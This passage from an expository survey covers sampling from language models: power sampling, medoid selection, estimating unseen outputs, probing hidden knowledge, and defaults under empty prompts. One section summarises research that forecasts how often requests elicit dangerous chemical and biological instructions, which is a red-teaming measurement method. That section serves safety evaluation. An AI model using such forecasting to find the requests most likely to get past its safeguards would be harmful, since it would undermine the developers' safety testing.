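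For independent tosses, this is the same as lowering the temperature to $1/4$, but for text it is not. Suppose a model gives a single "Yes" reply 40% of the time and three different "No" replies 20% of the time each. Setting $\alpha = 2$ squares the probability of each complete reply, so "Yes" has a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the "No" replies have a total weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$. The model then says "Yes" 57% of the time. A temperature of $1/2$ instead squares the probability of the first word, regardless of how the reply could continue. The weights are then $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for "Yes" and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ for "No", so the model says "Yes" 31% of the time.

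In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used the power distribution to get better answers from small models without further training. Nobody can compute the sum in the formula, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities. The program writes part of an answer, picks a random position in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then accepts or rejects the new version at random, favouring versions that are more probable under the power distribution. It repeats this many times as the answer grows.

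With $\alpha = 4$, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on competition mathematics problems from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whether its answers are correct, reached 78.5%. On programming problems, the method raised Phi-3.5-mini's score from 21.3% to 73.2%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics scored only 13.4%. Karan and Du concluded that the models could already reason better than ordinary sampling suggested. However, low temperature alone raised the mathematics score to 69.0%, about three-quarters of the gain. The full method also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

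Others have reduced this computing time. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports generating replies more than ten times faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial answers in parallel, and reports a speed-up of 7 to 40 times, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 tests.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that any of these methods samples from the power distribution. When they ran *Power-SMC* with 64 parallel answers, the final 64 came from only six distinct beginnings. A much simpler program that periodically copied the most probable partial answers did almost as well on the mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B (70.0% against 70.6%). Talwar and colleagues think the methods succeed because they search for probable text, and that matching the power distribution contributes little.

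They then trained models to match the power distribution directly. This gave the best results of any method on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that already followed instructions, with 78.4% on the mathematics problems, but on the base model the answers collapsed into very short ones. So the preference for short texts returned once a method got close to the power distribution, and the earlier methods had avoided it because they didn't get that close.

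Sharpening can also reverse a majority. In the "Yes" and "No" example, most ordinary samples say "No", but with $\alpha = 4$ about 84% say "Yes", because each of the three "No" replies is less probable than the "Yes" reply. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that this affects systems that draw several answers and take the most common one. Sharpening lowered their scores in seven of nine tests, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In a representative case, the correct answers gained probability overall, but the strongest wrong answer gained more.

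A sharpened sample may therefore be a better answer to a mathematics problem, but it is a worse guide to what the model usually writes. Ordinary samples are better for estimating how often a model outputs "No".

### One ordinary sample

Ordinary sampling is fairer than taking the mode because it gives no kind of reply more weight than it has in the model's distribution. For example, if 30% of a model's replies recommend seeing a doctor, a random reply has a 30% chance of recommending one. A long sample will also almost certainly come from the typical set.

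We can learn more from one sample about features that repeat within it. If a coin is tossed 100 times, each toss is a separate piece of evidence, so 57 heads would show that the coin probably favours heads, and roughly by how much. Similarly, one long story can give a good idea of how long the model's sentences tend to be and how often it uses dialogue. But a story has only one ending, so it can't show how often the model would choose that ending.

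Members of the typical set can also have very little in common. Two random sequences of 100 tosses of the coin agree on about 52 tosses, compared with about 50 for a fair coin. They have similar numbers of heads, but in different places. Two essays from the same model might have a similar style and length but make opposite arguments.

Someone with access to the probabilities could look for an especially typical sample by choosing one whose log-probability is close to the average. For the coin, any sequence with 60 heads passes this test, and there are $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ of those. The test is even weaker for text, because log-probability depends heavily on length. A dull reply could easily have the same log-probability as a bizarre one if the dull reply were longer.

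Eikema and Aziz found that single samples were also poor translations on average. On test sentences, random samples averaged 22.4 across the six language directions on METEOR, another score for similarity to a human translation, while beam search averaged 28.6. The samples as a group had realistic lengths and vocabulary, but any one of them could contain an unlucky word choice, so a person has to compare several samples to find a text without one.

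### The sample most like the others

The usual way to remove accidents is to take an average. Texts cannot be added together and divided, so a different kind of centre is necessary. The medoid is the member of a group that is most similar, on average, to the other members. Given samples $x_1, \dots, x_S$ and a similarity measure $s$, it is:

$$x_{\text{medoid}} = \underset{x_i}{\arg\max} \; \frac{1}{S-1} \sum_{j \ne i} s(x_i, x_j)$$

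The medoid is always something that the model actually wrote, so it cannot be blurred or half-finished unless one of the samples was.

Translation researchers use a more general form of the idea, minimum Bayes risk decoding. It chooses the text $h$ with the highest expected score when the model's own distribution supplies the "correct" translations $y$:

$$h^* = \underset{h}{\arg\max} \; E_{y \sim p}\left[ u(y, h) \right]$$

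Here the utility function $u$ scores how well $h$ would do if $y$ were the right answer. In practice, a program draws some samples, uses them as both the candidates and the possible right answers, and picks the candidate with the highest average score. If the utility is a symmetric similarity measure, this candidate is the medoid of the samples.

Choosing the mode, the most probable text, is a special case of maximising expected utility. If the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, a text's expected utility is its probability. As Eikema and Aziz point out, exact matching makes little sense for translation, because a sentence has many good translations. If the utility also gives credit for close matches, an empty translation does badly because it has almost nothing in common with the model's other translations.

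In a test with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the utility, the chosen translation scored 28.8 on average on test sentences, well above the 22.4 for a single sample and about the same as beam search at 28.6. It did better than beam search on the languages with little training data and worse on German. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so using many samples takes a lot of computation.

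Which text is central depends on the similarity measure. In the coin example, if the measure counts the tosses on which two sequences agree, the sequence with the highest expected score is the mode, 100 heads. It agrees with a random sequence on 60 tosses on average, while a sequence with 60 heads agrees on only 52. If the measure instead compares the number of heads, every sequence with exactly 60 heads is a centre, and these sequences are ordinary members of the typical set.

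The same thing can happen with five short replies to a question about when a bridge was built. One measure counts the words that two replies share, and the other compares the years:

| Reply | Words shared with the other four | Total difference in years |
|---|---|---|
| The old bridge opened in 1870. | **9** | 160 |
| The bridge opened in 1920. | 8 | 110 |
| The old bridge opened around 1930. | 8 | 140 |
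| Workers finished it in 1900. | 3 | **90** |
| It was built around 1890. | 2 | 100 |

Counting shared words selects the first reply, which has the most typical wording but the most extreme date. Comparing the years selects the fourth, which has the middle date and unusual wording. Both are reasonable choices, and which is useful depends on whether the reader cares about style or dates. Anyone who uses a ready-made similarity measure is also choosing which features matter, perhaps without knowing it.

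### When the replies fall into groups

A medoid is least informative when the samples form separate groups. Suppose someone asks a model whether to accept a job and draws 100 replies. Of these, 54 recommend accepting, 45 recommend declining, and one describes either choice as possibly right. Suppose also that the similarity is 0.8 between two replies with the same advice, 0.2 between two with opposite advice, and 0.6 between the undecided reply and any other.

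On average, a reply that recommends accepting then has a similarity of 0.53 to the others, and one that recommends declining has 0.47. The undecided reply has 0.6, so it is the medoid, although it is the only one of its kind in 100 samples. Without it, the medoid would be a reply that recommends accepting, and the reader would not learn that nearly half the replies recommend declining. If the groups were closer in size, another 100 samples could easily produce a medoid with the opposite recommendation.

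The obvious remedy is to group the replies, then choose a medoid for each group and report the group's size. Here the reader would see one reply in favour, marked 54%, one against, marked 45%, and perhaps a third, marked 1%. This summary is far better, but it is no longer one text, and much of its information is in the percentages. The choice of similarity measure also becomes more important, because it determines which replies count as the same.

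### Averaging images without blur

With an image generator, one can construct an average picture instead of choosing an existing one. Averaging many pictures pixel by pixel gives a blurry result, like the uncertain parts of an autoencoder's reconstruction. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, 2026) avoids the blur by averaging inside the generator, before the picture is finished.

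They work mainly with versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written prompt into an image. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. The early steps determine the overall layout and the later ones add detail. The randomness comes from the starting noise, so different noise leads to a different picture.

The method begins with 1,000 noise patterns and one prompt, such as "dog". At each step, a layer near the middle of the network produces a list of numbers that reflects the content of the unfinished picture. The program averages these lists over all 1,000 pictures. It then adjusts each noisy picture $z_i$ slightly, 300 times over, to bring its own list $H(z_i)$ closer to the average $\bar{A}$:

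$$\min_{z_i} \left\| H(z_i) - \bar{A} \right\|^2$$

After that, the diffusion model removes some noise as usual, and the program repeats the procedure at the next step. The pictures become alike first in layout and then in finer features. About halfway through the 20 steps, the adjustments stop and the model finishes the pictures normally. By then they are so similar that any one of them can serve as the average. This average is sharp because the model added the details to a single composition. Computing one average takes about ten hours on a high-end consumer graphics card.

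The average images are easy to interpret. The average for the prompt "freedom" shows the Statue of Liberty. For "Italy", the averages from four versions of Stable Diffusion all show a scene like a Venetian canal. The average soldier is male in two of the versions, more gender-neutral in a third, and a female cadet in the style of Japanese animation in the fourth. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues suggest using such images to find biases and to see how further training has changed a model.

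Separate groups cause the same trouble with pictures as with text. The average for "fan" is an electric fan, and other kinds of fan disappear. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and a picture halfway between the two would make no sense. So Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues first generate ordinary pictures and group them with CLIP, a separate model that places pictures with similar content near each other. A user can also group them by a chosen feature, such as dog breed, with a model that answers questions about images.

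Averaging within each group worked poorly at first, because pictures that CLIP places together can be far apart in the generator's internal representation. Training a small add-on for each group to steer the generator towards pictures of that kind solved the problem. The grouping still depends on CLIP and inherits its biases.

The evaluation used 12 concepts, covering animals, people, objects and abstract ideas. For each concept, the method produced ten averages from each of ten sets of 1,000 starting points. The ten averages from one set were much more alike than those from the two closest rival methods, with an average distance of 0.03 on a measure based on CLIP, against 0.17 and 0.18. The method's averages were also slightly closer to the 1,000 ordinary pictures (0.179, against 0.195 for the next best method), and a program trained to predict human preferences rated them highest. A plain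 average of the pictures' compressed codes was perfectly consistent but blurry, and much further from the ordinary pictures, at 0.47.

The main comparison leaves out the medoid, the picture among the 1,000 with the lowest average distance to the rest. It would be a strong rival, because it is also a picture the generator actually produced and finding it doesn't require a ten-hour calculation. The new method's small lead in closeness to ordinary pictures would be more convincing if it also held against the medoid.

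A sharp average can also mislead because, like the sequence of 100 heads, it can combine details that are each likely but rarely occur together. Suppose 60% of a model's pictures of soldiers show a helmet, 60% show a beard and 60% are set outdoors, independently of each other. An average that followed the majority on each feature would show a bearded soldier in a helmet outdoors, but only 22% of the pictures would have all three features. With ten such features, only 0.6% would have them all. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues' method averages internal numbers instead of taking votes, so the effect may be weaker, but a viewer still can't tell from the picture how common the combination is, or whether 60% or 99% of the model's soldiers are male.

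### What a text version would need

This method relies on several features of diffusion models that an ordinary language model lacks. A diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step, so a given layer always represents the whole picture, even when the picture is unfinished. A language model writes from left to right, so at the fiftieth token one story may be in a description of the weather and another in the middle of a conversation. The average of the model's internal numbers for the two need not correspond to any story.

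A diffusion model also forms a picture's composition before its details, whereas a language model has to produce its opening words before any of the plot. The noise in a diffusion model can change by tiny amounts, which lets the program move each picture gradually towards the average. A language model's text can't be adjusted this gradually, because the model chooses between whole tokens and there is nothing in between "Monday" and "Tuesday".

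Codes for whole texts would solve part of this problem, because they can change gradually. But averaging codes in Pathak and colleagues' text autoencoder produced muddled text, so the method would need codes whose averages still produce coherent text. Some experimental language models generate text by diffusion, revising the whole passage over a series of steps, and they may be a better place to try the method.

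A simpler version would work with an ordinary language model. A person could ask the model for 100 outlines of a story, sort them into groups and choose the medoid of the largest group. The model could then write 100 stories from that outline, and the person could choose their medoid. This settles the plot before the wording, much as a diffusion model settles the layout before the detail, and the result is always a text the model wrote. The procedure would still need one similarity measure for outlines and another for stories. A fair test would repeat it with new samples and check whether the resulting stories were alike, and whether they were closer to the model's ordinary stories than a medoid chosen directly from those ordinary stories.

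## How much of a model can a finite number of samples reveal?

A summary built from 1,000 samples leaves out anything the model could have written but didn't. The writer Gwern Branwen made this point in a July 2020 tweet, quoted in the forum thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020): "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen was writing for users of GPT-3, a large base model that OpenAI had recently begun letting outsiders try.

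Those users disagreed about what GPT-3's mistakes showed. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker opened every session with the same prompt, a short series of questions and answers. Critics linked to his results as proof that GPT-3 was stupid. In the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, Branwen replied that a bad prompt or bad settings could turn a nearly certain answer into one that appears less than once in a billion tries. Arram Sabeti argued similarly in *GPT-3* (2020) that a failure shows only that the prompt didn't work.

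Marcus and Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about". Their record of the tests, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, lists 157, most of them run at two settings. They designed the questions to be difficult and dropped those that AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, answered reasonably. The tests prove that GPT-3 made certain mistakes, but they can't show how often it made mistakes in general or rule out that a better prompt would have avoided them.

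Selecting samples can also make a model look better than it is. The person who started the *Replicating* discussion worried that people were rerunning GPT-3 until it wrote something good and then sharing only that. A correct answer may also be luck. A program that names one of 200 capital cities at random has a 99.3% chance of naming the right one at least once in 1,000 tries. So a single correct answer shows knowledge only if guessing would rarely have produced it.

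No number of samples can show that a model would fail under every possible prompt. A testable claim has to specify the prompt (or a way of drawing prompts), the temperature, a rule for recognising the behaviour and a rate. An example is "given this prompt at temperature 1, fewer than 1 in 100 replies name the right author". The temperature matters because at temperature 0 the model gives the same reply every time, so 1,000 samples provide no more information than one.

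### Behaviours that never appear

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of a model's replies. The chance that $n$ independent samples all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate still compatible with seeing nothing, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a behaviour is absent from 1,000 samples, its rate is probably below 0.3%, but a service that sends ten million replies a day could still produce it in 30,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million samples with no occurrences.

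The bound assumes that the samples are independent, that they come from the distribution of interest and that the observer recognises the behaviour every time. If the observer misses half the cases, the bound doubles. The bound also applies to only one behaviour at a time. Someone who checks 1,000 samples for 100 behaviours that each occur in 0.3% of replies should expect to miss about five of them.

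### Estimating the unseen total

Things that are individually rare can together make up most of what a model writes. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate their total probability during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. If $N_1$ is the number of different items that appear exactly once in $n$ samples, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

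To see why this works, take one sample out of the collection and ask whether the same item appears among the rest. It doesn't if the item came up only once. So $N_1/n$ is the share of samples that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. More exactly, an item $x$ with probability $p(x)$ appears exactly once with probability $n\,p(x)(1-p(x))^{n-1}$, which gives:

$$E\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^{n-1}$$

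The right-hand side is the expected probability of everything still unseen after $n-1$ samples.

Suppose a person asks a model 1,000 times to name a city, and 30 cities come up exactly once. The next reply then has about a 3% chance of naming a city that hasn't appeared yet. If the person asks for essays instead and all 1,000 are different, the estimated chance that the next essay will be new is 100%, so the samples have covered almost none of the distribution. But if only four of those essays reach a conclusion that no other essay reaches, the next essay has only about a 0.4% chance of reaching a new conclusion.

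So a collection of samples can be nearly complete in one respect while missing almost everything in another. The estimate also doesn't show what is missing, so the unseen 3% could be one city or 500.

### Averages and whole distributions

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, possible texts of 20 tokens. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) describes the fundamental challenge of language modelling as having an infinite set of possible word sequences but only a finite set of data. A language model addresses this by predicting one word at a time, so what it learns from one text helps it predict others. Someone who only counts complete samples can't use one text to estimate the probability of another in this way.

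Averages are much easier. Take any feature that a reply either has or lacks, such as recommending a doctor. If the true rate is $f$ and the rate among $n$ samples is $\hat{f}$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$P\left(|\hat{f} - f| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

About 2,050 samples are enough to estimate the rate of a feature to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many texts are possible, whether two or $10^{94}$. One set of about 5,900 samples is enough to estimate the rates of 1,000 features, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are within 3 points. The observer must choose the features before looking at the samples, because anyone who reads them first can always find some feature that is common in them by chance.

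An error of 3 percentage points is too large for measuring a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of samples. To estimate a rare rate to within about a fifth of its value, an observer needs to see the behaviour roughly 100 times, which at a rate of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples.

The whole distribution is far harder to recover. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of the $10^{94}$ texts, and we estimate its distribution from the frequencies in 1,000 samples. The distance between the estimate and the true distribution is almost exactly 1, although the same samples give a good estimate of the share of texts that contain a common word.

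A cleverer method would not help the observer without some further assumption. Suppose a second model writes only texts from a secret, randomly chosen half of the $10^{94}$. The distance between the two models is 0.5, but the observer could not tell them apart from their samples until some text came up twice, which would take on the order of $10^{47}$ samples. Real models aren't built like this, but the example shows that inferring a whole distribution from samples requires assumptions about that distribution.

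### Correct answers that never come up

Someone who wants to know what a model knows may care most about answers the samples missed. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models have factual knowledge that they don't express. They needed a definition that would apply both to a model's outputs and to its internal numbers, so they defined knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For a question with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and a method $S$ of scoring each answer using the model, knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

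$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[S(a) > S(w)]$$

An external method can use only the model's token probabilities, and an internal method can also use the numbers computed inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external method.

The researchers tested three post-trained models with seven to nine billion weights: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they drew 1,000 samples at temperature 1 and added the model's answer with the randomness switched off. Another language model judged which answers were correct. In 64% of the questions, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so they added it by hand.

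They compared three external methods: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the model's internal numbers.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

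| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranks three of these pairs correctly, the "True" method ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

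The probe's average $K$ was higher than that of the best external method for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. "True" was always the best external method. A person without access to the model's internals can therefore learn more by asking the model about a particular answer than by waiting for the model to produce it, but they have to think of the answer first.

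In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9%, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model had never produced it. This figure fell to 7.2% after excluding questions where the model had given a correct answer in different words. More samples would probably not have helped much. For the questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability covered.

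Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose the best of the 1,000 samples. This raised accuracy from 21.2%, for the model's usual single answer, to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list when it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of the questions, though the researchers suggest that some of these correct samples were guesses.

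This is good evidence for Branwen's maxim, but "knows" is a strong word for some of these cases. In the Volvo example, the probe gave even the best answer a score below 0.5, so it would have marked every answer as wrong. The example still meets the definition, which requires only that the answers be in the right order. The 9% also depends on how many wrong answers the model gave to each question. A random ranking would put the correct answer first 1 time in 11, or about 9%, if there were ten wrong answers, but only 1 time in 201 if there were 200. Inserting a wrong name from the same dataset would be a useful control, because it would show how often the probe favours any name the model hadn't produced.

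The experiment used one wording per question, and another wording might have produced some of the missing answers. Gekhman and colleagues also used only fairly small models because the experiment was expensive, so the gap may be a different size in larger models.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Developers have a similar problem with dangerous behaviour, which may not appear in a test of 1,000 requests but may appear after release. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem, using models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random prompts and tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the top choice. They used about four billion runs to establish the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, which in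 most cases was too few to find even one occurrence by counting.

Their best methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts that are more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for drawing them more often. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a certain word, and the model produces the output for 1% of those prompts and never for any others. A researcher who tests 1,000 prompts containing the word will see the output about ten times. Multiplying 1% by 1/10,000 gives the true rate of one in a million, which would otherwise take millions of runs to measure.

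The prompts that matter are hard to find. Wu and Hilton searched for them using gradients, which show how small changes to the prompt would affect the token's score. This requires access to the weights. They also tried methods that extrapolate from the model's internal numbers without finding any example of the output. These did worse than the search, though the better one still beat plain counting. The experiments used single tokens from tiny models, a much simpler case than dangerous advice in a conversation.

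Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Two requests that both fail to produce the behaviour in a test may have probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion, and a simple record of successes and failures doesn't show this difference.

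Their method uses the most dangerous requests in the test to predict the most dangerous ones in a larger collection. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds, they assume that for large $n$:

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

They fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Then a tenfold rise in $n$ cuts $-\ln Q$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold rise, one request in 10,000 will have a probability of at least about one in 460, and one in 100,000 will have a probability of at least about one in 60. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this pattern, but doesn't guarantee it.

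The main tests concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The average error over that range was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

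These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which the researchers could calculate from token probabilities. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used only samples, drawing 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests. They predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. So an outsider who has only samples could use the method. In the main tests, the researchers made forecasts from only 100 to 1,000 requests. At 100 replies each, that would take roughly 10,000 to 100,000 samples, or more if the behaviour were very rare.

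The method goes beyond the rule of three by assuming a shape for the distribution and using more information about each request. It also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues checked it only on collections up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Even a perfect forecast for the single worst request would not determine the overall risk, because small risks accumulate across requests. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, at least one will almost certainly get one.

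### Imitating a language without identifying it

A result in learning theory shows that a learner can sometimes produce correct new examples of something without ever working out what it is. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, treat a language as an infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly chooses a language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. The learner can check whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, but it never sees a string labelled as wrong and gets no feedback on its guesses.

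Identification means that, after some point, the learner always names the correct language. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that this is impossible for many lists of candidate languages. Generation requires only that, after some point, every string the learner produces is new and belongs to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one method achieves this for every such list.

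A simplified version of one of their examples uses whole numbers instead of strings. The candidates are "all whole numbers" and, for every starting point, "all whole numbers from here upwards". The opponent reveals −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. At some point the learner must guess "from −1 upwards", because that may be the truth. The opponent then reveals −2 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −2 upwards", then reveals −3, and so on for ever. The language is "all whole numbers", but the learner never settles on it. The learner can still easily generate new members of the language by naming a number one higher than the highest so far, which belongs to every candidate that is still possible.

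This learner never produces a negative number, even though half the language is negative. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a tension between validity and breadth. Their general method stays valid by generating strings from a part of the language that may keep shrinking. Someone who checked only whether its strings were correct would not notice that parts of the language were missing.

The theorem is about sets of strings, so it applies only loosely to a language model's distribution. At temperature 1, a standard model gives every token some probability, so the set of texts it could write is all texts. Identifying that set reveals nothing about the particular model, because models differ in the probabilities they give those texts, which the theorem doesn't cover. Samples from a model are also drawn at random, not chosen by an opponent, so counting how often each text appears would eventually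 recover the whole distribution. But for long texts, this would take far more samples than anyone could collect.

*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies how many samples and how much computing time a learner needs to approximate a distribution. In its setting, every string that satisfies a hidden rule is equally likely, and the learner must build a program whose output distribution is within a chosen total variation distance of the true one. With unlimited computing time, the number of samples needed depends on the VC dimension of the family of possible rules, which measures how flexible the family is.

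A distribution can be very easy to recover from samples if it is known to belong to a simple family. Suppose each string has 100 yes-or-no features, and a rule requires certain features to be "yes". If it requires two, $2^{98}$ strings satisfy it, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. Each of the other 98 features is "yes" half the time, so the chance that at least one of them is "yes" in all 20 samples is about 1 in 10,000. An observer who knows what kind of rule to look for can therefore almost always recover the entire distribution from 20 samples.

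Nobody has such a short list of possible rules for a large language model, and some families of rules are hard to learn even when the samples contain enough information. Under a cryptographic assumption, Kalavasis and colleagues construct a family for which no reasonably fast program can learn to produce the right distribution, even though fast programs can find a rule that fits labelled examples and can generate strings once the rule is known.

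A person could train a second language model on many samples from the first and treat it as a copy. Even if the total variation distance between the two models were small, the copy might not have the same rare behaviours. At a distance of 0.01, the copy could lack a dangerous reply that the original gives once in every 200 samples.

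## Is there a neutral prompt that shows a model's own defaults?

The rates in the last section all depended on the prompt. A model that recommends a doctor in 30% of its replies to one question might do so in 90% of its replies to another, and never in a poem. Someone who wants to describe the model in general could average over contexts. Here a context $c$ means the whole prompt, including any instructions that the user doesn't see. The average is:

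$$p(x) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

The model determines $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of the text $x$ in a given context $c$, but the observer has to choose $p(c)$, how often each context occurs. Suppose a model recommends a doctor in 80% of its replies to medical questions and 1% of its other replies. The overall rate is 40.5% if half of all prompts are medical questions, but about 5% if one in twenty is. A company could use the prompts its customers send, and the resulting rate would describe its service well until the customers started asking about other things.

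Researchers have also looked for a neutral prompt, one with so little content that the reply would show only the model's default behaviour.

### Simulator and simulacra

One view of base models implies that no prompt is neutral. Its supporters call the model a simulator and the characters and processes in its text simulacra, by analogy with physics. The laws of motion determine how a solar system changes from one moment to the next, but the starting positions determine which of many possible solar systems develops. Similarly, a base model is a rule for extending text, and the prompt is the starting position. From the opening of a crime story, the same model can produce both a murderer and a detective, who want opposite things.

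On this view, "does the model know this fact?" is an incomplete question. Suppose a base model is continuing a text that is about to state the boiling point of alcohol. It will probably give the right number in an encyclopedia article, but may be more likely to give a wrong one in a school essay full of mistakes, because such essays usually contain more mistakes. The wrong number is a good prediction of how the essay continues, and shows little about whether the model could have given the right one. A better question might be how easily a prompt can bring the fact out. The model knows a fact well if it states it after any of dozens of short, ordinary openings.

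Critics have asked what the word "simulator" adds, since it would fit almost any system that works step by step, including a chess program. Defenders reply that the chess program AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, would not continue in his style. Its training rewarded winning, whereas a base model's training rewards matching the data, whoever wrote it. The word may also mislead people into thinking that the network contains a working copy of a writer's mind. A network may imitate people by quite different means, just as an actor can play a general without thinking like one. Many defenders accept this and say their claim is only about the text.

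The view fits post-trained models less well. Post-training steers most conversations towards one character, a helpful assistant, and makes the replies less varied. A manner that appears in thousands of conversations on different subjects can reasonably be called a default, though only for conversations in that format.

A network can have knowledge of its own even if its behaviour depends on context. Its weights are the same in every context, and Gekhman and colleagues sometimes detected a correct answer inside a network that never wrote it. But their probe also used the network's internal response to one particular wording of each question.

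### Starting from nothing

For a base model, an empty prompt is arguably more neutral than most. Developers usually separate training documents with a special marker, so a model given only this marker begins a new document. If the model has learned its data well, its samples will resemble the training documents, in roughly the same proportions. The weights $p(c)$ in the formula then come from the training data. But the developers chose the proportions in that data, for example by including more code or repeating their best sources, so the samples reflect their choices too.

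The start of a document is also an unusual context for a model. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared how much training text models copied with no prompt, with ordinary sentences as prompts, and with the opening words of real training documents. Models copied much less with ordinary sentences than with real openings. With no prompt, they copied about as much as with real openings, and sometimes more. For OLMo 3, the longest copied passage in each text averaged 53 tokens with no prompt, about twice as long as with a real opening. Judging these models by their unprompted text would therefore greatly overestimate how much they copy in ordinary use.

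Another model in the same comparison, DFM Decoder, wrote mostly in Danish without a prompt. About 11% of its texts contained a passage of at least 50 tokens from a Danish collection, while 1.9% contained one from the other collection tested. In one sense Danish is the model's default language, but this would be a poor guide to what it writes when prompted in English.

One might expect a model with no information to treat all tokens as equally likely. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) tested this on seven models with empty prompts, random characters and nonsense syllables, among other inputs. It uses a measure called entropic deviation, which compares the entropy $H(p)$ of the next-token distribution with the highest entropy possible for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

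$$\mathrm{ED} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log |V|}$$

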